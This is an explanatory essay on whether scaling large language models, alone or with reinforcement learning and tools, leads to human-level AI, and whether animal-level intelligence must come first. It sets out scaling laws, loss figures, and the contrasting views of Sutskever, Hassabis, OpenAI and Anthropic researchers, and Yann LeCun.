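# Whether scaling language models leads to human-level AI, and whether animal-level intelligence must come first

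## What the dispute is about

Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. For several years their makers improved them mainly by scaling, which means building bigger networks and training them on more data with more computing power. Many researchers expect this work to lead to human-level AI, a machine that can do what people can do across all domains. Most of the field calls this artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Others expect the work to fall short of that. The most prominent of them is Yann LeCun, who holds that language models lack a cat's or dog's understanding of the physical world, and that machines must reach animal-level intelligence before they can reach human level.

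In the late 1980s, LeCun built the convolutional neural network, the design behind much of modern image recognition, and he later shared the Turing Award for work on deep learning. According to Dina (2026), *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, he spent 12 years at Meta and then left to start AMI, a company with a reported $1 billion in seed funding and no plans to build a bigger chatbot. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, an interview by the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will some day match people in every domain, so the dispute is about how to get there.

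### How a language model works

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) splits the sentence "Leiden is beautiful in summer." into seven tokens. The common words stay whole, the rarer name is split into "Lei" and "den", and the full stop is also a token. Splitting rare words keeps the vocabulary small (about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model) and lets the network handle words that were not in its training data.

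The network takes the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "Leiden is beautiful in", it might give 30 per cent to "summer", 25 per cent to "spring" and almost nothing to "cheese". During training, the correct answer is the token that comes next in the document. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. If the correct token is "summer", the loss is 1.20 at a probability of 30 per cent and 0.51 at 60 per cent. An algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Nobody has to label the text by hand, so the method can run over trillions of tokens. To write, the model picks a token using its probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. This is called autoregressive generation.

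Developers first train a model to make predictions over a vast body of data, a stage called pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then train the model further, partly on worked examples and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The score sometimes reflects human preferences, but for mathematics and code a program can often check the answer instead.

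Pretraining trains a model to predict what somebody wrote, while reinforcement learning with a checker rewards any answer that passes the check, including a valid proof that no human ever wrote down. The claim that a model only imitates its training text is therefore fair for a freshly pretrained model, but it describes the models people now use poorly.

Reinforcement learning also trained models to reason at length before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a riddle as an example: something dark in the morning light lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it drowns. A model without the reasoning step answered "a sugar cube" and defended that answer. A reasoning model went through the riddle line by line, tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, identified which fitted badly, and settled on the coffee bean. It still produced one token at a time, but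 it produced many more of them before giving its answer.

Developers extend these models beyond text in two further ways. They can cut an image into small squares and turn each square into the same kind of list of numbers that represents a word, so that one network processes both. They can also wrap the model in ordinary software that lets it search the web, run code, store notes and see the results of its actions. Van Duijn and colleagues call this software the harness and give the equation agentic LLM = LLM + harness. ChatGPT is one such combination, and GPT-5 is one of the models it has used.

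### What scaling buys

The faith in scaling rests on a regularity that researchers can write down. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the average loss per token, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the minimum loss, set by the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove because a sentence can always continue in more than one way. The second term is the loss added by having a finite network, and the third is the loss added by having finite data. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The formula is called Chinchilla, after a model with 70 billion parameters that the team trained on 1.4 trillion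 tokens to test its conclusions. The formula gives the following results for those two numbers, and then for both multiplied by ten.

| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Floor (E) | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Cost of finite size (A/N^0.34) | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Cost of finite data (B/D^0.28) | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| Loss (L) | 1.94 | 1.81 |

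Training computation grows roughly with N times D, so the second model needs about a hundred times as much as the first. Its loss is only about 6 per cent lower, because most of the loss is a floor that even a perfect predictor could not get below. The part above the floor halves, from about 0.25 to 0.12. The smaller model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among 6.9 equally likely tokens, compared with 6.1 for the larger model and 5.4 for a perfect predictor.

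The constants are less reliable than the shape of the curve. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published plot and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. With their corrected constants, the floor is 1.82 and the worked example goes from 1.97 to 1.89, a smaller gain than before. Extrapolation adds more error. In tests in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), a Chinchilla formula fitted to small training runs predicted larger ones less accurately as the gap in computation widened. The hundredfold jump in the table is well within the range where accuracy declined.

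Even a perfectly reliable formula would only forecast prediction error, which is not a measure of intelligence. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. They had 60 people guess the next token in passages of web text, 18,530 guesses in all. People got 29 per cent right, while GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, got 56 per cent. A model with 125 million parameters, hundreds of times smaller than Chinchilla, also beat every participant. Seven people kept going for about five hours and did no better than the average. Some of the gap comes from the odd way tokens split words, since it shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens. Still, if next-token accuracy measured intelligence, this small model would have been more intelligent than the people it beat.

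Models with lower loss tend to be more capable. Chinchilla, for example, had a lower loss than a model four times its size and beat it on a wide range of tests. It is harder to predict which abilities will appear at which loss. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separate a weak scaling hypothesis, that loss keeps falling along such a curve, from a strong one, that new cognitive abilities emerge as it falls. Training a bigger model tests the weak version. They argue that no result could count against the strong version, because it does not specify in advance which abilities will emerge or when. That seems right about the general thesis, but the objection doesn't apply to a forecaster who names an ability and a date.

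### Three claims that people run together

"Scaling language models will get to human-level AI" can mean quite different things, and so can its denial. It helps to keep three claims apart:

1. The text-alone claim: a model that only predicts text will reach human level if it grows large enough.
2. The systems claim: a system with a language model at its core will reach human level once developers have added images, reinforcement learning, long reasoning, tools and further improvements of that kind.
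3. The animal-first claim: dog-level AI, meaning AI with a dog's grasp of the physical world and its ability to learn and act there, must come before human-level AI.

A person can consistently reject the text-alone claim and accept the systems claim. They might think that no amount of written description will teach a machine how a full cup behaves when a hand knocks it, but still expect a language model to learn this from video, practice in a simulator, or using a robot arm. Industry practice is already moving in this direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone.

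Much of the public argument conflates the two claims. In November 2026 LeCun said that training on text alone would never produce human-level AI, in an interview reported in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). That statement contradicts only the text-alone claim, and many people who build language models would agree with it. But LeCun rejects the systems claim too. In an episode of the podcast The Information Bottleneck, *EP20* (2025), he said "It's just never going to work" after going through the usual additions: synthetic data, thousands of people hired to coach the model, and new variants of reinforcement learning.

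The systems claim depends on which systems count as built on a language model, and that boundary can move. LeCun told Manyika that a model is no longer a "pure" LLM if it generates many candidate answers and a second network picks the best. Language models could never succeed if every successful addition disqualified the system, and they could hardly fail if every system containing one counted. A reasonable test is whether a network that generates tokens autoregressively chooses the actions. If it does, the system is built on a language model, whatever else it contains. A system does not qualify if a different kind of model plans and the language model only puts the plan into words. LeCun's own proposed design, JEPA, which predicts an abstract summary of the data rather than every detail, would not qualify either.

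The animal-first claim is independent of both. Someone could accept it and still think language-model systems will succeed, gaining a dog's competence from video and robots before they reach human level. Someone else could reject it, expecting language-model systems to fail and a quite different design to master law and mathematics long before it can cross a cluttered room.

The two sides do not divide neatly by employer. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known defence of the text-alone claim in 2023, when he argued that predicting the next token well requires understanding the reality that produced it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic build the systems that the second claim is about. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has publicly argued with LeCun over whether human intelligence is general. Tom Zahavy, also of Google DeepMind, is closer to LeCun's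 view. According to IT之家, he thinks language models lack the creative leap of human genius and need simulated bodily experience to build physical intuition. In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun granted that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, but said the approach is weak in the physical world, which is far harder to predict than language (IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026).

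### What "human-level" means

All three claims contain the phrase "human-level", which people use for at least two targets. One is everything people can do, including nursing, plumbing and cooking in a stranger's kitchen. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test of this kind, in which a machine has to go into a random house and make coffee. The other is only what a person can do at a computer. Hassabis's definition, a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", is closer to the second. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, note that it appears to exclude physical tasks such as locomotion. Definitions based on paid work, like the one in OpenAI's charter ("most economically valuable work"), fall between the two, since much paid work is physical.

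Dan Hendrycks and colleagues make the most measurable proposal. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and adapts the test batteries psychologists use on people to give a score from 0 to 100 per cent. The systems of 2024 and 2025 failed the test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes their profile as jagged, with high marks for knowledge and severe deficits elsewhere, above all in storing new long-term memories. That result is dated, because newer systems have since appeared, but the test still shows that defining AGI involves choosing which abilities count, since a machine could score 100 per cent and be unable to clear a table.

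LeCun, a co-author of the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues, objects to the word "general" altogether. The argument is that evolution equipped people for the tasks that kept them alive, and they feel general only because they cannot perceive what they are unable to do. Magnus Carlsen, the best chess player in history by human standards, is weak compared with ordinary chess software. Tasks that people find easy, such as walking or seeing, turned out to be hard for computers, while tasks that people find hard, such as chess, turned out to be comparatively easy, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. LeCun therefore prefers the term "advanced machine intelligence", or AMI, which he says he pronounces like the French word for "friend" in a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*.

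Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain is general because it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have too little of these to handle more than a small fraction of possible problems. Both points are true, and neither refutes the other. People can be worse than machines at chess and still be far broader than anything else yet known. The objection that human intelligence is specialised also has no bearing on whether language models will reach the human level, since they could match a specialised set of abilities.

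The definition of human-level AI does matter for the claim that animal-level intelligence must come first. If human-level AI must be able to do everything people do, it must handle objects and move about at least as well as a dog, so it is close to true by definition that dog-level AI cannot come later. If it only has to match people at work done on a computer, the claim is a bold prediction that no machine can match people at writing, programming or science until it understands how things move and fall as well as a dog does.

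## The case that scaling gets there, alone or with additions

In a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever argued that a text predictor could become intelligent because, to predict well, it must "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token" (quoted in Rushing and Gomez-Lavin). Something in the world causes people to write what they write. A weather report depends on the weather, and the next line of a proof depends on what follows from the line above.

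Sutskever links this to compression. A computer can store a token to which a model gave probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so a model that predicts better can compress the same text into a smaller file. Memorising the training text helps little, because researchers test the model on passages it has never seen. One could store a long table of the planets' nightly positions entry by entry, but a file containing the law of gravity, the starting positions and a few corrections would be much shorter. On this view, training similarly pushes a network towards short descriptions of whatever produced the words. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call this the compression hypothesis. They note that statistical theory may favour a simple summary of the data, but that researchers make a further inference when they assume this summary is something like a simulation of the world.

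The essayist Gwern Branwen, who wrote the best-known defence of the "scaling hypothesis" in 2020, argued that a network first learns which letters are common, then which words exist, then grammar, moving on as the easy gains at each stage run out. Removing the remaining errors requires some grasp of the subject. To predict the text of a story, for instance, the network has to keep track of which characters have died. Bigger networks trained in the same way should therefore show more and more sophisticated behaviour, because that is the easiest way left to reduce the error.

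Sutskever's example was a detective novel in which the model has to predict the killer's name when the detective announces it on the last page. It can hardly do this well without having followed the clues, but the example also shows how little the training score depends on such moments. If there are eight equally likely suspects, a model that has solved the crime has a loss on that one token about 2.1 (the natural logarithm of 8) lower than a model that guesses evenly. Averaged over a novel of 130,000 tokens, the difference is 0.000016. The signal recurs wherever the next word depends on a chain of reasoning, so a large enough network can learn from it. But a low average loss is weak evidence that it has, since a model could have an excellent average without ever solving a crime. This fits the finding that a small model predicted the next token better than every human participant. A commenter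 on *The Slogan Strikes Again*, a forum post about compression, wrote that the human "compressor is much more universally applicable".

A model trained to imitate people might also be unable to surpass them. Patel asked Sutskever, the argument's most famous advocate, whether next-token prediction could ever do so, and he thought it could. He suggested that a good enough model, asked what a person wiser and more capable than anyone alive would do, might extrapolate an answer. In the same conversation, though, he did not claim that training on text alone would be enough, and said that this exact paradigm would quite likely not be the final form of AGI and that its successor would probably combine many earlier ideas.

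### The Bitter Lesson

Supporters of scaling also point to the history of the field. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, describes a pattern he sees repeating over seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which is satisfying and gets quick results. Later, a general method based on search or learning, using far more computation, outperforms the hand-built program.

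An article on the economics site Econlib describes several real cases of this pattern. In chess, brute-force search on specialised hardware beat programs that encoded human strategy. AlphaZero later learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without human openings, and surpassed systems that domain experts had helped to build. In computer vision, programmers designed edge and shape detectors by hand until convolutional networks learned better ones from data. LeCun built the first of those networks, so he is not an opponent of learning at scale.

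That is also why the lesson cannot settle the present dispute. It favours general learning methods over hand-coded knowledge, but LeCun's JEPA is also a general learning method, and its supporters also want to train it on vast amounts of data. Sutton does not think language models are a good example of the lesson, and he never claimed in the essay that researchers already have the right general method. As Brent Buckner, a reader of the Econlib article, pointed out in a comment, calling for a better learning algorithm does not refute Sutton. History does support betting against any plan that depends on hand-coding how the world works.

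### What developers scale now

In 2020, scaling meant training larger networks on more text. As of late 2026, developers also scale reinforcement learning and the computation a model uses while answering, and they keep improving the underlying algorithms.

Some of them still regard prediction as the source of everything else. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the current version of Sutskever's view. Pachocki writes that the many techniques of modern AI are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data. He also published loss figures that companies normally keep secret. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce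 groundbreaking results in mathematics. A loss of 0.99 is equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.76 to choosing among about 2.1.

OpenAI measured these losses on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training, so they are not comparable with Chinchilla's. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the published points. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

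Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed this as confirmation from inside a closed laboratory that pretraining still improves models. It is evidence against the view that this first stage of training had stopped yielding gains. But OpenAI plotted the losses against dates, and Raschka would like to see them plotted against training computation. Without that plot, outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better data and methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, since the test set is small.

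Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4, which is nearly three years older. Yet GPT-5.2 is clearly more capable in use. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 must therefore have come after pretraining.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who co-wrote OpenAI's original scaling-law paper, made a similar point in reply to Pachocki. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) accepts that loss can forecast a model's strength right after pretraining, but says it doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the examples, which pair a model's loss with its score on AECI, an index of general capability.

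| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. With the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, o1 scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than the others, yet it scored only 10 points above GPT-4o and 12 below o3. Scores also rose, though by less, across three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 130 to 133 to 140, while their loss hardly changed.

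In *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), a later conversation with Patel, Sutskever described how reinforcement learning works on long problems. The model may take thousands, or hundreds of thousands, of steps of thought and action before a grader scores its solution, and training then applies that score to every step. If a certain way of checking one's work tends to appear in correct solutions, the model will use it more often. This procedure is inefficient, because the model learns nothing from a long attempt until it finishes. Sutskever expects developers to add a value function, a component that estimates partway through whether the attempt is going well, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong.

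The effect appears in broader measurements too. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In a November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist looked at companies separately and found that progress roughly doubled in speed once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025, rather than accelerating steadily across the industry. The simplest explanation, nostalgebraist suggests, is that each company sped up when it began large-scale reinforcement learning. If that is right, part of the recent acceleration comes from a change that can speed up each company only once.

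Developers can also scale a model by letting it use more computation when it answers, which does not require a new training run. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, finds that some models benefit from longer thinking only up to the largest amount they used on a task during training. Some newer models keep improving far beyond that amount, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. A model trained on problems that take an hour might then benefit from thinking for a week. This extra thinking does not lower the pretraining loss. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki notes that chain-of-thought reasoning leaves a model's perplexity unchanged.

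### How much of the progress came from size

To find out how much each ingredient contributes, researchers first need a common scale, because most tests become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests. They assumed that a model's score on a test follows

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent. When C equals D, the model scores 50 per cent. A computer then searches for the values that best fit all the scores at once. GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On an imaginary test with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, those values predict scores of 23 and 88 per cent. Two models that never took the same test can still share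 a scale, provided that enough other models link the tests together.

On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Ho and colleagues also used the scale to estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, meaning that better methods reach the same capability with about a sixth of the computation needed a year earlier. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations achieves what would have taken 3.6 × 10^27 two years earlier. They acknowledge that a single number is a crude summary of capability. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that involved images.

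A year later Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, described the same trend. He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23, so 10^26 is some 170 times as much, but public estimates of Anthropic's runs had typically been higher. The 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply there that the claim covers only "most" of the models, so Anthropic's largest may have used more. Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, also credited much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, as 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法*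 (2026) reports.

At face value, this counts against the idea that size alone is enough. If enlarging the network had accounted for most of the progress, whoever ran the largest training job would have had the best models. But the effects of algorithms and scale are hard to separate, so it would be just as wrong to conclude that size matters little.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to do so by experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public recipe for building a model and a public collection of text, then trained small models on different combinations of the two and gave them ten fairly easy tests. Over the period, better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two effects were largely independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient, a gain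 of a little under twofold a year. That is well below the sixfold estimate, but the experiment covered only pretraining and used runs of at most 10^19 operations, ten million times smaller than 10^26. Patel and Han think better model designs mattered mainly because they made very large runs possible. Without them, training becomes unstable or too slow as the network grows.

Other methods help little until the run is large. In a hypothetical example from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, a design that makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient might make one of 10^25 four times as efficient. A developer with only small computers would see little reason to keep the design.

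The search for better algorithms also uses a lot of computation, because researchers have to test many ideas and most of them fail. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the rate of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research computation to the power 0.45. In this model, doubling labour alone multiplies the rate of progress by 1.46, while doubling both labour and computation doubles it. Kaplan also accounts for this, calling computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

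Different kinds of algorithmic improvement support different conclusions. Some let a model reach the same loss with less computation. These have much the same effect as adding computation, so they bring human-level AI closer if scale suffices. Training models to reason by reinforcement learning, however, produced abilities that lowering loss had not produced for a similar amount of computation. That history fits the systems claim very well but fits the text-alone claim poorly. A 2022 forecast that more pretraining alone would sustain progress would have done poorly over the next three years, and it took an idea from outside pretraining to sustain that progress. Developers may need another such idea.

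### The view that something is still missing

Many researchers think the language model will be the base of a human-level system, but that someone still has to invent another part of the system.

Sutskever, who left OpenAI and founded the company Safe Superintelligence, set out this position in his November 2025 conversation with Patel. He described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, when a reliable recipe gave companies a low-risk way to spend money but left them short of ideas. He said that text is finite, and he did not believe that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He concluded that the field was back in an age of research, "just with big computers". In a follow-up post, he said that scaling the current approach would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. This was less of a reversal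 than many people thought, given what he had said in 2023 about the final form of AGI.

Sutskever thinks the missing ability is generalisation. He said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and he illustrates this with two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are a more extreme version of the first. Developers collect every contest problem they can find, invent more, and train models on all of them. He suspects that some training tasks are also inspired by the tests companies want their models to do well on, which would explain how models could score so highly and still alternate between two bugs, reintroducing the first each time they fixed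 the second.

This differs from LeCun's diagnosis. Sutskever grants that people may see and move so well because evolution gave them a head start. But mathematics and programming are far too recent for evolution to have given people a head start in them, and people learn those from little data too. He concludes that people have a better method of learning in general. On that view, a machine would need this better method, which it could apply to text or anything else, but it would not first need a dog's understanding of objects.

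Some of Sutskever's evidence is now a year old and out of date. OpenAI's page for its new model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out by playing. That score makes it hard to maintain that the system copes only with what it has practised. But it does not show how much training on other games the model needed, and Sutskever's main complaint was about the amount of practice.

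Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind takes a related position but has more confidence in scaling. In December 2025 he said that developers should scale current systems as far as possible, because scaling will be at least a key component of AGI and could be all of it. He guessed, though, that one or two more breakthroughs would be necessary. In interviews around that time, he said he thought systems still needed to learn after training, plan over long periods, remember better, and perform consistently, so that a model that solves very hard problems doesn't fail at easy ones. The economist Joshua Gans, whose work Econlib describes, offers a reason why inconsistency might persist despite more scaling. In Gans's model, larger systems have smaller gaps in their knowledge on average, but gaps remain, and users can't see where they are until they encounter one.

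Both Sutskever and Hassabis name continual learning, which means learning lastingly from experience during use. Developers normally fix a network's parameters after training. From then on, the model can keep new information only in the text it is currently reading or in notes that the surrounding software stores. The notes help a good deal, as a diary would help someone who could form no new memories, but they do not make the model better at the work itself, as months of practice would. Adjusting the parameters for a new task, the obvious remedy, tends to damage what they already encode about old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

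Sutskever thinks the field underrated this problem because the word AGI suggests a finished mind that can do every job on the day of its release. By that standard a human is not an AGI either, since people start out knowing very little and learn as they go. He would rather aim for something like a brilliant, eager fifteen-year-old who could then train as a programmer or a doctor. Patel added that copies of such a system could learn thousands of jobs at once and pool what they had learned, which people cannot do.

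Success here would confirm the systems claim only if the improved network still chose its actions by generating tokens. Sutskever has opinions about the method but said he could not discuss them freely. He expected a system that learns as people do to arrive in about five to twenty years.

### Whether anything could refute it

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin objected in 2024 that claims about what more scaling will bring rule out no outcome. Pachocki's figures strengthened this objection, because he can match losses to abilities in retrospect, but no one had listed those matches beforehand. According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a loss below 0.8 went with transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

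Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI would get from 0.76 to that range in about five or six months at the rate Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, or in about three years at the older rate. But he does not say which capabilities he means, so it is hard to imagine a result that would prove him wrong.

Part of the difficulty comes from how researchers score abilities. Suppose an arithmetic answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 80 per cent of the time, independently, will answer correctly 11 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per token, it will answer correctly 35 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, 90 per cent of the time. Steady improvement on individual tokens therefore looks like a sudden leap in arithmetic. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite work by Schaeffer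 and colleagues, who found that the GPT models' apparent leap in arithmetic disappeared once they gave partial credit. So researchers could have predicted some abilities that seemed to appear suddenly if they had tracked a measure such as accuracy per token.

Forecasters can therefore make better predictions than they have. Ho and colleagues extended their trend to a capability score of about 4.4 by October 2028, a forecast that can be proved wrong. But the score is only an average over many tests, and a system could reach 4.4 without being able to learn from a month of work. Sutskever's position is easier to test than Pachocki's because it implies that scaled-up systems will fail at something specific. He would be wrong about what scaling leaves out if developers only scaled up the 2025 recipe and the resulting system learned an unfamiliar trade with as little practice as a good apprentice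 needs.

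## LeCun's case that text is too poor a source

LeCun's main complaint is that developers train models on the wrong data, whereas Sutskever thinks that models learn too little from the data they get. LeCun argues that people learn most of what they know about the world by watching it and acting in it, mainly in the first years of life, and that very little of this knowledge is ever written down. If so, a model trained on everything ever published could still lack things that a toddler knows.

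### The toddler and the internet

LeCun usually supports his case with a calculation. In the version that IT之家 reported, a typical model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which is nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. At about three bytes a token, 30 trillion tokens come to 9 × 10^13 bytes, or roughly 10^14. A child's optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second. According to Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, that figure comes from about a million nerve fibres per eye, each carrying about one byte a second. At that rate, 10^14 bytes take 5 × 10^7 seconds to arrive, or about 13,900 hours. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, so the child has received slightly more data through the eyes than the model received from text.

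LeCun used different figures in March 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*.

| | March 2024 | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10^13 bytes | 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 9 × 10^13 bytes |
| Optic nerves | 20 megabytes a second | 2 megabytes a second |
| Seen in 16,000 hours | 1.2 × 10^15 bytes | 1.2 × 10^14 bytes |
| Child's lead over the model | about 58 to 1 | about 1.3 to 1 |

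The training text had grown, and LeCun had cut his estimate for the optic nerves to a tenth of the earlier figure, so the child's lead in bytes almost vanished. His conclusion did not change. If bytes measured how much a learner could learn, the later figures would put the model and the child about level, but LeCun thinks they are far apart. The calculation is useful mainly for correcting the intuition that a model's training text contains far more data than any creature could experience. Thirty trillion tokens contain only about as many bytes as a child takes in during early childhood, although LeCun estimated in 2024 that a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read ten trillion.

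Video is also highly redundant. A child who stares at a kitchen wall for a minute receives 120 megabytes, which by LeCun's count is as much data as 300 novels, and learns almost nothing after the first second. LeCun replies that self-supervised learning depends on redundancy. In this kind of training, which includes next-token prediction, a network learns to predict a hidden part of its data from the visible part, which is possible only if the visible part carries some information about the hidden part. One video frame helps to predict the next because objects persist and move smoothly, so a network that exploits the redundancy is learning some physics. Data with no redundancy would look like random noise, and a network could learn nothing from it.

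This is a good answer, but it makes the argument depend on how much structure the data contains and whether a learner can find it, rather than on the number of bytes. Text is redundant too. At Chinchilla's loss, a token carries about 2.8 bits of information rather than the 24 bits in three bytes, so the 30 trillion tokens would shrink to about 10^13 bytes. The same calculation for the optic nerves would need an equally good predictor of what a child will see next, and LeCun complains that nobody has built one.

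The podcast's host, Lex Fridman, objected that language already compresses a great deal of knowledge into few words. He suggested that people would joke about something like knocking a cup off a table, and that a model could learn from a trillion such jokes that cups fall and some break. LeCun accepted that a model could learn from text that nobody gets from New York to Paris by snapping their fingers. But he thought most of what babies learn about objects is absent from text, because people don't need to tell each other what they all already know.

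This argument is much better than the calculation because it concerns what people leave out when they write, and they might leave the same things out of more text of the same kind. It is also harder to check, because nobody can search trillions of tokens for everything they imply, and Fridman's trillion jokes might well imply a lot.

### What people blind from birth know

People blind from birth have missed the visual data, so they provide some evidence on how much it matters. When researchers asked blind and sighted adults to judge how similar words are in meaning, including visual words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse", the two groups' judgments were virtually indistinguishable, according to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*. Blind children also use colour words and verbs like "look" and "see" in the right contexts. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on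 Embodiment*, a review, says that blind people's knowledge of objects and events that others usually learn about by sight strongly resembles that of sighted people.

LeCun told Fridman, though, that touch has a similar bandwidth to vision, and hearing a little less, so a blind child still receives an enormous amount of data. Blind people seem to make good use of it. In the ratings collected for *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, blind participants associated the meanings of words with touch more strongly than sighted participants did, in every category except animals. A person can learn by touch that a cup is solid, that it tips over, and that it is empty.

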